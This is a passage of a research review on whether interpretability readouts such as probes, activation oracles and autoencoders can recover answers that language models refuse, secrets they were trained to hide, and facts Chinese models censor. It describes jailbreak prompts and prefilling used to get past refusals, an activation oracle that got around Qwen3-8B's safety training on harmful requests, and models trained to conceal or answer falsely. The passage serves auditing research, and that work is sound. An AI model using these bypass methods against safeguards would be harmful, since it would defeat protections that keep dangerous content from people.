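Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for specific refused answers in activations recorded without any attempt to bypass the refusal. They tested the 9-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 6-billion-parameter version of Yi. They asked about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Every question called for a number, such as a country's homicide rate, the divorce rate in an occupation or the share of a politician's statements that are lies.

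The labels came from two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusal training. One put five invented examples with randomly chosen answers before the real question, and the models always replied with a number. The other asked the model to play an amoral character and worked 81% of the time on average. The probes' task was to predict these numbers from activations for the innocuous prompt, which only named the country, occupation or person.

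For the larger Gemma, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the jailbroken answer was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, which is about half at 0.7 and 81% at 0.9. Correlations were significantly lower for the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Questions about countries had the highest correlations on average. For average IQ by country, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

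A second experiment used base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Base models answer such questions without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on a base model's activations and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat version's activations. On many questions, especially about countries, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. They often did badly on questions about political leaders and invented people. Where the probes transfer, instruction training can't have greatly changed how the activations encode the relevant information.

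The third experiment tested whether the decoded values line up with other things the model says. For each question, Shrivastava and Holtzman sampled 15,000 pairs, such as two countries, and asked which had more of the property. They turned the replies into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

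An item with a score of 1 should beat an item with a score of 0 about 73% of the time. For the larger Gemma, the probe's rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the rankings from the comparisons. The agreement was stronger on average for countries.

### What the probes recovered

This method is of little use to someone who wants a refused answer, because the labels used to train the probe had to come from a jailbreak. A jailbreak prompt that works on enough countries to train a probe will usually work on the remaining countries too, and it gives the answer directly. Labels can come from a base model instead, but then the base model can answer the question itself. The experiments are more useful for studying what refusal training leaves intact.

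Even there, the models did not refuse many of the questions. The average refusal rate across all models and questions was 63%, with large differences between questions. Of the 12 questions about occupations, the larger Gemma refused six more than 90% of the time but answered five others more often than not. It always stated an occupation's yearly income, and it refused to give the share of women only 10% of the time. Shrivastava and Holtzman single out the questions about share of women and IQ for agreement with the pairwise comparisons. The IQ question is better evidence because its refusal rate was 80%.

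The 63% average also mixes refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. A model is right not to state the age of an invented person, because there is no answer to withhold. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that both types share a commitment to refuse, which the model then develops differently for each.

Shrivastava and Holtzman stress that most of the properties have no reliable true value, so the probe's target is the number the model would give, which may be a stereotype. The activation for a country's name probably contains a good deal of information about its wealth and region, and the model's estimate of average IQ may follow from those. A probe could learn the same relationship from the training labels and predict the refused answers well, even if the model computed no IQ estimate while processing the name. One could test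 this by predicting the jailbroken answers from a few public statistics, such as income per head, and measuring how much adding the activations improves the predictions. Shrivastava and Holtzman report no such comparison.

They examined whether the models make up answers when a jailbreak demands them by training further probes on activations from the jailbreak prompts themselves. With the five-example prompt, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the role-play prompt, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They note that such gains may mean the models invent answers to suit the jailbreak, but later call the gains surprisingly small and take them as preliminary evidence of stable underlying "beliefs". Both interpretations may be partly right, because a correlation of 0.7 from the innocuous prompt leaves half the variation unexplained. The models could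 have a stable association with the country and still invent much of their answers.

The choice of layer is a lesser problem. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each question, which makes weak results look stronger, since one of several dozen layers will often do fairly well by luck. But such luck is very unlikely to produce correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 across many questions. The weak results for political leaders and invented people also suggest that the probes can't fit just any set of numbers, since if they could, they should have done well there too.

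The claim that models actively use the decoded information has less support. The pairwise questions also needed a jailbreak, and to save computation nobody checked how often the models refused them without one. Agreement between two sets of jailbroken answers shows only that the model is consistent. To show that it uses the probed information, a researcher would have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the comparisons change. Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated these experiments, and all three models are small and several generations old.

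### An activation oracle and 100 refused requests

Probes can't recover a refused explanation or set of instructions, because nobody can label such answers with a number. An activation oracle replies in free text, so it might be able to. *Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for that model.

The experiment used 100 harmful requests and sampled 50 replies from the target model to each. Another copy of Qwen3-8B graded every reply for refusal (1 or 0) and for how specific and convincing it was (1 to 5 each):

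$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{10}$$

A refusal scores 0, and a reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.7. The percentages below are average scores, which are not quite the same as the share of requests answered.

| Who replied, and to what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Target model, request as text | 1.9% |
| Oracle, request as text | 12.7% |
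| Oracle, activations from the target's reading of the request | 1.5% to 37.5% |
| Oracle, activations from the target's own reply | 0.5% to 36.8% |

The ranges cover different token positions and two ways of wording the question to the oracle. Most combinations scored far below the top of the range. For activations from the target's reply, the first wording scored at most 3.1% at any position. The second wording scored 36.8% at one position, 8.1% at the next best, and below 5% at the rest. The first wording scored 0.5% on the same activations that gave 36.8% with the second.

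The few occasions when the target complied do not explain the best result, because the score was 36.6% on only the replies that the grader had marked as full refusals. The scores were nearly all-or-nothing, and 36.0% of the oracle's outputs received full marks. The high scores are unlikely to be a chance result of trying two dozen combinations, because the standard errors on the best ones are only two to three percentage points.

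*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* offers two explanations. The target may have worked out harmful content internally and the oracle decoded it, or the oracle may have identified the request from the activations and written the answer itself. The second is possible because this oracle is itself Qwen3-8B with a small adapter. Qwen learned to refuse harmful requests that arrive as text, but it may not refuse a request that arrives as activations.

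The 12.7% baseline doesn't rule out the second explanation, that the oracle reconstructs the request and answers it. It would count against that explanation only if refusal worked equally well when the oracle reads activations and when it reads the request itself, which is the point in dispute. The rise from 1.9% to 12.7% is also hard to interpret, because the adapter was not the only change. The target reasoned before replying in the first baseline, but reasoning was switched off in the second.

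Activations from the target's reply are better evidence for decoding, because the oracle receives none from the request itself, but they can still convey the request. Attention carries information from the prompt into every later position, and the target's reply included written reasoning, which would normally discuss what the user had asked for. So the experiment can't rule out text inversion (recovering the words a model was given) with activations from either the request or the reply.

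The size of the effect is uncertain because the grader was sometimes too lenient. It gave full marks to one output that only described what kind of answer would follow, and to another on a different subject from the request. An oracle may produce such descriptions more readily than a chat model, because its training rewards statements about another model. If so, lenient grading raises the oracle's scores more than the baselines'. Some outputs were specific and on topic, so grading errors don't explain the whole effect, but nobody has checked a sample by hand to find out how many were.

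Several missing controls could separate the explanations:

- The oracle could answer the same questions with no activations, or with activations from an unrelated request. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a different task, on Chinese models, in which an oracle without activations gave answers as good as or better than one with them.
- The activations could come from a very early layer, where the model has registered the words of the request but has had little chance to work out a reply. High scores there would favour the new-format explanation.
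- The target could know something that the oracle does not. If the oracle then produced the right answer, it could only have come from the activations.

If the oracle generated the answers itself, they show that Qwen3-8B has the knowledge when it runs as an oracle, but little about what the target computed while it refused. The experiment covers one model, one adapter, one layer and one set of requests, and there seems to be no replication.

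### Does a refusing model work out the answer?

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined what information refusal depends on, mainly in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. He copied parts of the model's moral representations between 42 matched pairs of requests. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgements changed, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off. Refusal used little more of these representations than a single signal that the request was harmful, and about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside them. The refusal mechanism was largely new in the chat model, with only a weak forerunner in the base model.

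This kind of harm signal can come from the request alone, so a model could refuse before it retrieves anything. Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether OLMo-3 had also begun to form an answer. The result did not hold in Llama, where refusal drew on broader moral content.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show that models often know the answers to questions they refuse. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, both with the answer options and in open-ended form without them. Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended questions and Qwen about 1%. When shown the options and told to reply with a single letter, the models almost never refused. In this format, they were about as accurate on the questions they had refused in open-ended form as on those they had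 never refused.

Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, so these scores somewhat overstate what the models could have said unaided. The two formats also lead to different computations. In Llama, the answer letter became the likely output at layers 15 to 18, and the activations barely lined up with the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity with it (on a scale from −1 to 1) was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The open-ended versions of the same questions scored 0.11 to 0.12, and the refusal built up gradually from layer 11. Refusal hardly starts in the multiple-choice runs, so they don't show what happens inside the model during an open-ended refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the refusal wording through the layers of the open-ended runs, but not the correct answer.

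The clearest case of an answer being present in a model's activations during a refusal comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B, and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. The model never gave the answer when told to withhold it, but a linear probe on its activations just before it refused identified the correct option every time, on prompts the probe had not been trained on.

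In a further test, copying the activation at a single position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct option every time. This is weaker evidence than the probe, because the copied activation comes from a run in which the model was about to answer, and may already contain the answer. In the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the same copying no longer changed what the model wrote, though it still shifted the model's internal preference towards the correct option.

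The probe result shows that a model can work out an answer and refuse in the same pass, but this may not carry over to ordinary refusals. The prompt contained both options, so the answer was just a choice between two. The model was also told to hide the correct option, which arguably requires it to track which option is correct. A safety refusal doesn't require that. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with naturally worded harmful requests when they copied activations between runs, but they describe these checks as weaker and based on selected examples.

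Short answers are probably much easier to recover than long ones. A model can work out a name, a number or a choice between two options before it writes its first word. It can't do this for a long set of instructions, because it works out most of a text as it writes, and each sentence depends on the ones before. A model that stops after "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" hasn't worked out the later steps. Its activations might contain the topic, a general approach and perhaps the first step. If an oracle returns a complete procedure from those activations, it must have written much of the procedure itself.

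Short factual answers are therefore best for finding refused knowledge, and they allow a more direct test than any of these studies ran. A researcher could take questions with one-word answers that a model refuses in open-ended form but answers correctly in another format, and check how the readout ranks the correct word at each layer while the model refuses. If that word regularly ranked above equally plausible wrong answers, that would be good evidence that the model retrieves the answer and then suppresses it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent the answer in a form that the readout misses.

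## Can a readout recover a secret or a censored fact?

Researchers can test a readout by giving a model a secret and then using the readout to try to recover it. Cywiński and colleagues did this with three kinds of model, including the two mentioned earlier, one of which hides the user's gender and the other a secret word. They tried readouts and black-box methods on the same secrets, so their results show how much looking inside a model adds to questioning it.

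### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues made the Taboo models, which play a guessing game, by training copies of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant hints at a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") and 150 in which it refuses to reveal the word. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

The gender models are also copies of Gemma 2 9B, trained on 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. For example, when asked how much iron the user needs each day, the model for a female user learned to answer 18 mg and the model for a male user 8 mg. The models were also trained on 150 examples of declining to answer when a user asks what gender the model has on file for them.

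The third model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and an instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. Training used about 43,000 examples of following the coded instructions and 5,000 of not revealing them. Because the secret is in the prompt, a readout that finds it shows that the model decoded the string rather than remembered something. The original Llama could already decode Base64 to some extent.

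A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received the type of secret to look for, one prompt, the reply, and the output of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Another model rated how close each of the five was to the real instruction, and the best rating counted. For the instruction task, Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that can't decode Base64 itself.

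Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking a Taboo model for a hint. Others demanded the secret outright, and the models usually refused. The table gives the auditor's scores. Random guessing would score 50% on gender. The instruction scores are average similarity ratings, not the share of correct guesses.

| What the auditor saw besides the prompt and reply | Word, after a hint | Word, on demand | Gender, on demand | Instruction, on demand |
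|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 1% | 50% | 13% |
| Top tokens from the logit lens | 84% | 4% | 66% | 21% |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 62% | 1% | 87% | 26% |
| Tokens most similar to those features | 85% | 3% | 61% | 42% |
| The model's continuation of a reply begun for it | – | 4% | 95% | 96% |
| The model's continuation of a user message begun for it | – | 7% | 98% | 97% |

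The last two rows are black-box methods, which need no activations. The first, prefilling, starts the model's reply with words that imply it has already agreed to tell. The second makes the model finish the user's next message, on the theory that secrecy training mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant. Both beat every readout on the gender and the instruction, but they require a service that lets outsiders write part of the conversation for the model.

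How well prefilling works also depends on the wording of the opening. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for the gender models on separate validation prompts. Success ranged from 45% to 88%, and five openings were close to chance. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the right answers. An auditor who didn't know them could easily pick a bad one.

The readouts helped. Feature descriptions worked best for recovering the gender, and token similarity worked best for the instruction. The auditor probably caused some of the errors. It had only 4 or 8 billion parameters and struggled to ignore irrelevant items in long lists. A person or a stronger model could ignore them more easily.

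To check that the auditor was using information about the secret, Cywiński and colleagues also gave it readouts from the original models. On Taboo hints, logit-lens tokens from the original Gemma lowered its score from 42% to 19%, while those from the secret-keeping models raised it from 42% to 84%.

### Why a refusal may leave no trace

The logit lens scored 84% when a Taboo model was about to give a hint about its secret word and 4% when someone demanded the word, with the same layer and token positions in both cases. The model has to use the concept of gold to write a hint about gold, but it only has to recognise a demand to turn it down. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, so only a fraction of its refusals contain any trace of the secret.

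Refusals were much less effective at hiding the user's gender. Feature descriptions scored 85% on ordinary questions and 87% on direct ones. Cywiński and colleagues took these readouts from words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, where they expected the model to represent the user's gender. If it does so whenever those words appear, the information will be there whether or not the model later refuses.

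In an earlier draft of the paper, readouts did far better on Taboo. Those models were trained almost entirely on the game, which biased their activations towards the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten times as much ordinary chat data as secret-related data, and most of the Taboo result disappeared. Other experiments on narrowly trained models could be misleading in the same way.

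Black-box scores on Taboo are also low because training strongly suppressed the English token for the correct word. After prefilling, the model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". When Cywiński and colleagues combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language, the model gave the correct word much more often. The 4% and 7% in the table therefore understate what black-box methods can do.

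### Activation oracles on the same secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on these models, using prompts that demanded the secret. On Taboo, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier readout. On the encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched the best black-box method on gender and beat it on Taboo, but did far worse than prefilling on the encoded instruction. The oracle used a single question, whereas the earlier methods used up to four steps designed for each task.

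The Taboo result suggests that refusals contain more information about the word than the logit lens finds, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 secret words, while the logit lens's 4% is an average over three. The 4% also depends on a small auditor interpreting a list of tokens, whereas the oracle names the word directly. Even at 21%, the oracle is wrong about four times out of five, and it often answers confidently when it is guessing.

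For the instruction, the oracle had an advantage over the auditor. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which can decode some Base64, and it received activations from the whole prompt, so it might have recovered the coded string and decoded it itself. Its seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it read more of what the secret-keeping model had computed.

Several later methods look for the Taboo word by comparing the secret-keeping model with its original version. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give to possible next tokens. For a model hiding "smile", words such as "photos" and "selfies" stood out, although the model suppresses "smile" itself. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activations into regions and looks for regions that only the secret-keeping model reaches. It reports a region for each of 21 secret words, but it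 used the known word to choose the best region. Ranking the regions by how often the model reached them did not reliably pick out the right one.

Natural language autoencoders have had uneven results. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, results were weakest on Gemma-3-12B, where words related to the game, such as "hint" or "secret word", appeared at only one token position. More training may not fix this, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on Taboo models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

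### Facts that Chinese models censor

Secrets that a model learns in a short round of training may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in normal development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, models that Chinese developers trained to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, which suggests that they contain more knowledge than their answers usually show.

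The test has 90 questions on 12 topics. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, favouring questions it sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused. For the answer key, they took facts from 20 replies by GPT-4.1-mini to each question, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. This left more than 1,500 facts. The scores therefore measure how much a Chinese model reveals of what a comparable Western model says.

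Some of the methods changed only the prompt, while others changed the weights or the activations. Casademunt and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models, without any intervention, and 73% after fine-tuning it on general examples of honest behaviour.

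The increase is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the censored topics, so it couldn't have taught the model the missing facts. The facts didn't come from a Western model's writing either, because training generally worked better when the censored models generated the data themselves. The remaining 27% may include facts the model never learned as well as facts it still withheld.

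Two simpler methods also worked well. One put 16 correct answers to unrelated questions before the real question, and the other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a plain text. Both also greatly increased the number of true facts that DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B stated, although no method eliminated false answers. Putting random chat examples before the question helped too, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, which suggests that the methods work partly by disrupting the censorship and not only by encouraging honesty.

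Making the model continue the user's message had given the best black-box score in the table for each planted secret, but here it did worse than no intervention. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tended to stop after a few words, and Qwen3-32B usually wrote another censored answer. A method that works best on models built for an experiment may not work best on models that hide something because of their normal training.

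Sparse autoencoders, which had worked best on the hidden gender, revealed little about the censored topics. Casademunt and colleagues left Chinese keywords out of the process that generated the feature descriptions, so that the tool could not simply act as a search engine for text on those topics. A few features seemed to add information beyond the text, but most only responded to particular words in it. A single property such as "the user is female" may well have its own feature, while a detailed claim about events in 1989 is less likely to have one.

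### Is a probe better than asking?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations could be used to detect false answers. They trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples. The assistant makes the same statement in both examples of a pair, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and inaccurate information in the other. None of the pairs came from the test questions, yet the probes could often distinguish truthful from untruthful answers on the censored topics.

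The main alternative was to show the censored model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. The probe was less accurate than this method for Qwen3-32B and about as accurate for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute, because asking a model for a judgement often means generating a long reply.

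The results depend a good deal on how the question is asked. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it reported problems more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. All the accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded answers that were partly true and hard to classify.

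A probe of this kind can alert an auditor to a false answer about Tiananmen Square, but it can't supply the true account. Casademunt and colleagues relied on the model's generated text to recover the facts. Their results don't suggest that reading activations recovers more censored facts than good prompting does.

### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

Readouts may be more useful for facts that prompting can't bring out. Gekhman and colleagues found that a classifier trained on activations ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than token probabilities did. Their roughly 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. One asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives three kinds of score from Gemma 2 9B for six possible answers to this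 question.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

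Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Only the classifier ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses", a correct answer, in 1,000 attempts, so Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list. The classifier scored it below one half, so the activations were enough to rank it above the incorrect answers but not to identify it as correct with confidence.

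The practical gain was small. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the classifier raised it to 23.7%. The classifier reached 32.0% only when the researchers made sure the right answer was among the candidates.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most such knowledge is already visible in token probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. In pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more on the valid one about 89% of the time. A linear probe ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time.

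The model's scores thus contained a good deal of information about validity, but all of them were on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to less than one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe could rank 82% of pairs correctly when the model saw only the conclusion and not the premises, so the probe's success came partly from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

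A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though. They compared answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. They also compared the classifier with the model's own probability that an answer is true, which is close to the margin that Villuri and colleagues recommend. That baseline beat the other two probability scores in every setting but fell short of the classifier. The tasks also differ, since checking an argument requires only information in the prompt, while naming the maker of an obscure bus requires recall. Token probabilities may be nearly enough for the first but not the second.

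Part of the classifier's lead could also come from its training on about 2,000 questions with known answers, since the model judged its own answers without such training. Training could likewise help explain the result in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which found that probes trained on correct answers outperformed the models' own choices. The probes could have learned patterns in the tests that the models would not be expected to use.

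### Picking out the answer a model is hiding

All these models were trying to answer, whereas Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked at models that were told to answer incorrectly. The method borrows from a police test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For the language model, the details are the options in a multiple-choice question.

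Dingeto first took questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question $q$, he subtracted the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the correct one, and then averaged the results over all $n$ questions:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

For a new question, the readout scores each option as $x \cdot w$ and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose $w = (2,1)$, and two options have activations $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$. Their scores are $2+3=5$ and $6+1=7$, so the readout picks the second option, regardless of which option the model outputs.

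Across eight models from five families, the readout found the hidden answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On questions the models couldn't answer, it scored 28–40%. In Gemma 2 9B, ten known questions were enough to find a direction that worked 82% of the time. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

The readout could have scored well without identifying the true answer, by detecting the model's chosen lie and picking another option. This would always work with two options, and a simple probe scored 98.5% on such a task. Dingeto therefore used questions with more than two options, and fitted the direction on honest answers before testing it on dishonest ones. On this test, the simple probe fell to chance, while the new readout still worked. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option also made Gemma choose that option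 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This suggests that the model uses the information when it answers.

The prompt contained the correct option and the model had been told to avoid it, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues on withheld multiple-choice answers. Dingeto also tried trivia questions without options, using answers sampled from the model as the candidates. When the model was answering honestly, the readout picked the right candidate 71% of the time. Choosing the model's most frequent answer was right 56% of the time.

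With a model trained to hide its answers, the readout scored 74%, but a method that used only the text of the candidates scored 68%. The right answer to a trivia question is often the candidate most closely related to the question, which makes it easier to pick out without activations. Some candidates also came from prompts that got the model to answer properly, and anyone who can use such prompts may already have the answer.

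## Does the answer come from the model or from the reader?

Suppose a readout returns "gold" for a model whose secret word really is "gold". The answer is right, but it may not have come from the secret. The prompt may have contained hints, which the readout recovered from the activations. The reader, meaning the language model that turns activations into words, may have guessed. A probe may have responded to something else that tends to go with the secret. Longer readouts can also mix true statements with invented ones. Researchers can check for each of these problems:

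| Problem | Controls that expose it |
|---|---|
| The readout recovers the words of the prompt | Give a language model the text without the activations; compare activations from different models reading identical text |
| The reader answers from its own knowledge | Run the reader without activations; ask about facts that only the target model has learned |
| The reader invents plausible details | Swap in activations from a similar text; edit the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match |
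| A probe learns something that goes with the property | Try it on the original, untuned model, and on models that supplied none of its training data |

### Recovering the prompt

The simplest control for text inversion is to let a model read the prompt as text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, using the six kinds of factual question that Pan and colleagues had used to test LatentQA, such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% when it read the text, the same as a LatentQA decoder working from Llama's activations. For Ministral-8B, the averages were 68% from the text and 61% from the activations. High scores on these questions therefore can't show that a readout finds anything beyond the input.

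Li and colleagues then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They passed each reconstruction to an ordinary model, which answered the question without seeing any activations. This method also averaged 64% for Llama. So a readout could get these scores just by reconstructing the text, although the experiment doesn't prove that LatentQA decoders work that way. Reconstruction was much less accurate from a single activation than from a whole layer of activations, so an auditor can limit it by supplying fewer activations.

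*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes three tasks on which recovering the nearby text doesn't help. The target model was Qwen3-32B, and the oracle was the one Karvonen, Chua and colleagues had released for it.

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the number that the model was about to give as its answer. It returned the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem, even for 1 + 1.
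- **Sycophancy.** The researchers found about 200 questions on which the model changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. At best, the oracle ranked a swayed response above an unswayed one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- **Missing information.** The model worked on logic puzzles, some of which lacked a key fact. The researchers placed identical stretches of neutral text, such as "That means we only need to", in its reasoning on complete and incomplete puzzles. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases when nothing was missing and in 57% when something was. It never identified the missing fact.

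The puzzle test has the best design of the three, because the text is identical and only the model's situation differs. But the activations on a few neutral words may carry little trace of the missing fact. A probe trained on the same activations would show whether they contain it. In the arithmetic test, the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers without ranking first.

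Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the poor result on sycophancy to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". But that tendency shouldn't lower a ranking score unless the score came from the written answers rather than the probabilities behind them. They also found that the original oracle does better with more activations. Its average score for explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

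A test on a similar task suggests that such scores can still come from nearby words. The researchers behind the three tasks took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model changed course. They rewrote the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason, without changing the words that the oracle would read. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword that came just before those words. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that rule out text inversion.

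Natural language autoencoders have passed one version of the text-only test. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. They tried 32 ways of asking, and with almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The test shows that Qwen's activations contain more than Qwen can report, but an auditor who has the text and a stronger model wouldn't need the readout.

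### Answering from the reader's own knowledge

To separate what the target knows from what the reader knows, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on biographies and interviews of invented people, texts the reader hadn't seen. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted their name. The LatentQA decoder gave the right country 72% of the time, but a model without activations or any training on these people got 36% from the question alone. The decoder's accuracy therefore may not come entirely from reading the activations.

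In another version, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes so that they could no longer be guessed from the names. The decoder's accuracy was 8% or less for favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. When the attributes were also made up, it got nothing right.

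The activations did contain some of this information. With up to ten possible values for each made-up attribute, a linear probe picked the right one 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The probe had an easier task, because it chose from a list while the decoder had to write the answer. But the decoder scored zero even after Li and colleagues trained it on texts about such people.

The secret-word game is a better test of an oracle, because the word is in the target model's weights, not the oracle's. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tests each oracle on 20 target models, each of which hides a different word. Without activations, the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 models, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles were right 17–65% of the time, depending on the oracle and how the researchers obtained its answer, so the oracle's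 own knowledge can't be the main explanation. The experiment on refused requests had no such control.

### Inventing plausible details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of confabulation, which means producing details without any basis for them. A text gave the real name of someone with the stage name Jonn Hart. A natural language autoencoder's description correctly conveyed that the text was about a real name, but offered three different names, all wrong.

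Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had another model check the claims in its descriptions. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the text didn't refer to.

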